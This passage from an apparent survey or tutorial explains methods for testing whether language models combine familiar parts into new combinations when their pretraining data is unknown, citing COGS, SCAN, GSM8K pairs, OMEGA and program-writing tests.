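- Repeat the test on several splits with several random starting points, and report the spread. Choose the training settings on a random split, as Keysers and colleagues recommend, since tuning on data with the same gaps as the test reveals what kind of gap to expect.

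## Testing new combinations when the training data is unknown

A compositional split controls which combinations a model sees in fine-tuning or in the prompt, but not which ones it saw in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned from far more text. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen sentences like "the dog chased the hedgehog". If it handles "The baby liked the hedgehog" correctly, it may have put two familiar parts together or already known the combination. This problem is broader than contamination because it can occur even when the test questions themselves aren't in the training data.

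### Replacing the hedgehog

In 2022, Kim and colleagues measured how much seeing the held-out words in pretraining affects accuracy on COGS. They fine-tuned T5-base, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, and it got 83% of the COGS test right. Then they replaced each held-out word with a string of letters such as "bahufowu", after searching T5's training corpus to confirm that the strings didn't occur there. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%, depending on the kind of string. In a second version, they replaced each held-out word with a new token that wasn't used in pretraining. Accuracy fell to 32% or 6%, depending on the new tokens' starting values.

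Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. But an unfamiliar word may be hard to handle in any position, so they also tested new sentences in which the held-out words kept the role they had in training. The table covers only the lexical gaps.

| Held-out word | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real word | 97% | 96% |
| String of letters (four kinds) | 70–78% | 74–80% |
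| New token, random starting values | 79% | 37% |
| New token, average of existing tokens | 38% | 7% |

With strings of letters, T5 did at least as well in new roles as in familiar ones. The drop from 96% therefore seems to come from the strangeness of the words, and it is not evidence that T5 had trouble using a word in a new role.

New tokens did cause such trouble, but they may put pretrained models at a disadvantage. In one test, the fully pretrained T5-small scored 28%, while the same model without pretraining scored 75%. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the replacement based on what is being tested. Strings of letters resemble the unknown words that users type, while new tokens test whether a model applies a rule regardless of how it represents the word.

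The same results show that exposure doesn't guarantee success. If each of the 21 gaps counts equally, T5's scores with real words imply that its average on the three structural gaps was only

(21 × 83.3 − 18 × 96.3)/3 = 5%,

although web text is full of subjects like "the cake on the table". Yet the pretrained models that Jabbar and colleagues tested had no trouble with modified subjects. The models and the output formats may explain the difference. Either way, unknown exposure casts more doubt on a success than on a failure, since a model that fails on a combination it has probably seen has even less excuse.

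### What the remedies leave open

Replacing a word with an invented one leaves the sentence structure familiar. In "The bahufowu on the table burned", the noun is new but the phrase structure is ordinary English. Pretraining also helps in ways that don't depend on English words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on other languages, or only on computer code, significantly improved results on SCAN and COGS, while pretraining on protein sequences mostly made them worse.

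Pretrained models also differ greatly from one another. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compared six kinds of model on 18 splits. On the SCAN split that holds out "jump", T5 scored 95.0%, while BART, also pretrained, scored 0.4%, about the same as models trained from scratch. T5 and BART had presumably both seen phrases like "jump twice" during pretraining. The ranking of the models also varied between splits, with an average rank correlation of 0.22, but controlling the words made the rankings more similar.

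An evaluator can also invent rules and define them in the prompt. For example, "dax" could mean doing an action three times and "wug" could mean doing it backwards, and the test could ask for "dax wug jump". This kind of puzzle is still familiar, so a model can translate "dax" into "thrice" and carry out a combination it already knows. A model can also fail by losing track of a definition, so the evaluator should test each rule separately.

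Fine-tuning a model on a synthetic language with its own vocabulary and grammar removes more of the familiar material, though general skills from pretraining still carry over, as in Orhan's experiment with code. Each new test also needs a freshly generated language, because recent models may have trained on the commands in published ones such as SCAN, which has been public since 2018.

Only training a model from scratch gives full control over its training data, but the results then apply to that new model rather than the one whose training data is unknown. In experiments by Moisio and colleagues, more varied training data helped a small Transformer a great deal. Its failure when trained on the original COGS set is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on the far more varied text of the web.

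The remaining option is to search the pretraining data. This leaves the model unchanged but requires an open corpus. The developers of most leading models keep theirs private. Even with an open corpus, only some searches are easy. A string like "bahufowu" is easy to find, but checking whether "hedgehog" ever occurs as an object means analysing the grammar of every sentence that contains it, and even then the search misses equivalent sentences in other languages.

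When a model's training data are unavailable, researchers can use a similar dataset to estimate which combinations the model has seen. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, did this for CLIP models, which judge how well a caption fits an image. They used COCO, a public set of captioned photographs, to sort the test combinations in three benchmarks by whether the models had probably seen them. On artificial data, where they controlled the combinations, accuracy fell steadily as fewer combinations were familiar. Combinations missing from COCO may still occur in the real training data, so sorting by COCO can mislabel familiar combinations as new.

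### Predicting the score on a pair

Another approach accepts that the parts are familiar and asks whether a model does worse on the combination than its results on the parts predict. Suppose it solves the first step of a problem 90% of the time and the second step 80% of the time. If success on one step is independent of success on the other, it should solve both

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of the time. A score of 72% on the whole problem is then no sign of difficulty in combining the steps, even though it is lower than both separate scores. A score of 60% would leave 12 points to explain.

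In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems, in which the answer to the first problem becomes a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female, which makes 6 female Highland unicorns. In the second, Peter's locker is 6 cubic inches, a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches. The prompt uses X for the first answer, so the model has to solve the first problem before the second.

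They calculated the gap as

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂,

where S_comp is accuracy on the pairs, S₁ is accuracy on the first problems alone and S₂ is accuracy on the second problems alone with the number filled in. Using the new number for S₂ matters because it could make the second problem harder.

Most of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, fell short of the prediction. In four families, the cheaper model fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as the more expensive one, although their GSM8K scores were similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but under 60% of these pairs of school problems.

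Hosseini and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Memorised answers could not explain it, because most models did about equally well on the second problems with the original numbers and with new ones. Several models did worse on the first problem when a second one followed it, often because they overlooked a word like "each". Some also did worse on the second problem after solving the first correctly. When the second problem didn't depend on the first, having both in the prompt did little harm. This last comparison is the best evidence that models fail to combine the problems, because both prompts contain the extra text and only the dependence differs.

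An evaluator can split the gap in the same way. Suppose the model in the earlier example solves the first step 85% of the time when it is part of a pair, and when it gets that step right, solves the second 75% of the time. Its score is 64%, about 8 points below the prediction. About half of this comes from the first step, (0.90 − 0.85) × 0.80 = 4 points, and the rest from the second, 0.85 × (0.80 − 0.75) ≈ 4 points.

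### When independence fails

The product is the wrong prediction if hard first steps tend to come with hard second steps. Suppose a model solves both steps every time in half the problems, while in the other half it solves the first step 80% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The averages are still 90% and 80%, but the expected score is

(1 + 0.8 × 0.6)/2 = 74%.

A model that scored 72% would seem to have no gap but actually be two points short. Pairing unrelated problems, as Hosseini and colleagues did, largely avoids this error. For steps that belong to the same problem, the evaluator can run each step several times, multiply the two success rates within each problem, and then average the products across problems.

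Correlation between failures on the two steps can change the predicted score only within limits. If the model fails the first step in 10% of problems and the second in 20%, it fails at least one step in 20% to 30% of them. Its expected score on the whole problem is therefore between 70% and 80%, so a score of 60% is a real shortfall whatever the correlation. If the model is 50% accurate on each step, the expected score can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so this check works only when the model is good at both steps.

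Independence also fails when a wrong first answer can still lead to a right final one. If the second question is only whether a total is over 100, many wrong totals will still give the right answer, and the score on the pair may exceed the product of the two accuracies. With 1,200 pairs and accuracies like these, a gap of up to about 3.5 points could be due to chance.

### Skills trained apart and tested together

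Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled which skills a model practised before the test. Their benchmark, *OMEGA*, generates problems from 40 templates in six areas of mathematics, and seven of its tests each combine two skills. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 problems that used one skill or the other, then tested it on each skill alone and on problems that needed both.

Training greatly improved the separate skills, but in almost all cases the gains did not carry over to problems that combined them. The gains carried over better to harder problems of the same type. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles.

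The product rule doesn't apply here, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that one can't solve by using one skill and then the other. One test pairs finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers with finding the real roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4),

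which is x² + 1. The real roots are 1 for the first polynomial and 2 and −2 for the second, so a model that compared them would find nothing in common. It needs a further idea, such as applying the method for whole numbers to polynomials. A failure may mean that the model lacked this idea, and a success may mean that it had met such problems in pretraining.

A later study, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), gives models much more help. The researchers had GPT-5.4 Thinking break 354 mathematics problems into steps with known answers. Six open-weight models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, tried each step alone eight times. They also tried each whole problem eight times with no help, eight times with a list of the steps, and eight times with the steps and their answers. The researchers recorded a "composition gap" when a model solved every tested step at least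 once but never solved the whole problem, even when given the steps' answers. This happened on 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, or 24% to 37% after the researchers removed cases that a language model had flagged as grading errors.

These figures overstate how often models fail to combine what they know. Wang and colleagues chose problems that one of the six models, Qwen3-8B-Base, had failed eight times even though it could solve the individual steps, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary problems. The step tests were also easy to pass, because one success in eight attempts was enough. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of two steps would pass both tests 69% of the time.

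Most importantly, nobody tested the last step, which turns the intermediate results into the final answer, because testing it would have given that answer away. If a model has every other answer and still fails, the last step may simply be too hard for it. The researchers' audit also found that some lists left out a necessary step.

They looked more closely at 18 problems they had judged to be real failures to combine steps. When they gave Qwen3-8B, a different model from the one in the audit, the steps and their answers, it solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers, and another had a wrong answer to one of its steps. One case remains convincing. Qwen3-8B solved each step alone in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem eight times, even when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts. The study therefore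 shows that such failures exist, but not that they are common. In a small trial with ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded without help and 88.8% succeeded when the model had working code for the parts.

### Asking for the rule instead

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) propose dropping splits in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Since nobody can guarantee that a pretrained model hasn't seen a test combination, they show the model every combination and ask it to write a program that produces the right outputs.

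In their experiment, the input is a string of four letters. The first is A or B, the second C or D, the third E or F, and the fourth G or H, which gives 16 possible strings. The output is a grid of 16 cells, each containing a dot or an asterisk. Each position in the string controls four cells, and changing the letter there changes all four. A model that uses this structure can write a table with eight entries, one for each letter, that give the letter's effect on its cells. Otherwise it can list all 16 strings with their grids.

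The score measures how compact the table is. Each entry counts the letters and cells it mentions, so the ideal table has size 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 and the full list has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each string for which the program gives the wrong grid adds 20. With L as the total, limited to the range from 40 to 320,

score = 100 × (320 − L)/280.

A program with the ideal table and one wrong grid has L = 60 and scores 93.

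Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with four arrangements of the cells, using 30 sets of grids for each. These are the average scores for five of the models.

| | Rows | 2 × 2 blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
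| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule is equally regular in every arrangement, so a model that inferred each letter's effect separately should do well on all four. For the most part, the models did well only when each letter controlled one row, which appears as an unbroken stretch of text. Even then, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89.8 to 26.5 when the order of the letters no longer matched the order of the rows.

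A program can score near zero because it is wrong or because it is too long. With random cells, o3-mini's programs got an average of only 0.07 grids wrong out of 16, but they mostly listed every string. GPT-4o's programs were compact but wrong for nearly every string. Listing the strings is a reasonable way to reproduce 16 examples, so o3-mini's low score may reflect the kind of program it wrote more than an inability to find the rule. An evaluator should ask for the shortest program and report size and errors separately, as Xu and colleagues do alongside the combined score.

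A more basic objection is that a model may not answer by following the rule it states. To compare the two, the researchers also gave four models eight of the 16 examples and asked for the grids of unseen strings. With 2 × 2 blocks, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 86.7% of these grids right, but its programs scored only 1.9. Lucky guesses can't explain its accuracy, since a grid has 16 cells and every string has a different grid. Poor programming doesn't explain the low program score, because the model wrote a correct program every time when the prompt described the rule in words. Across the models, accuracy on unseen strings and program scores were not significantly correlated.

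This is a serious problem if the aim is to find out how a model will handle new combinations, because judging DeepSeek-V3.2 by its programs would have badly underestimated it. The written rule is still useful when the task is to produce a rule, as in writing software from examples. It could also help explain a model's answers if the evaluator first checked that the two agree. To check this, the evaluator could have the model write a program from half of the examples, run the program on the other half, and compare its outputs with the model's direct answers. Agreement on correct answers is only weak evidence that the model uses the same rule as the program, since different rules can produce the same correct grid. If the model and its program also make the same mistakes, the program probably describes what the model is doing.
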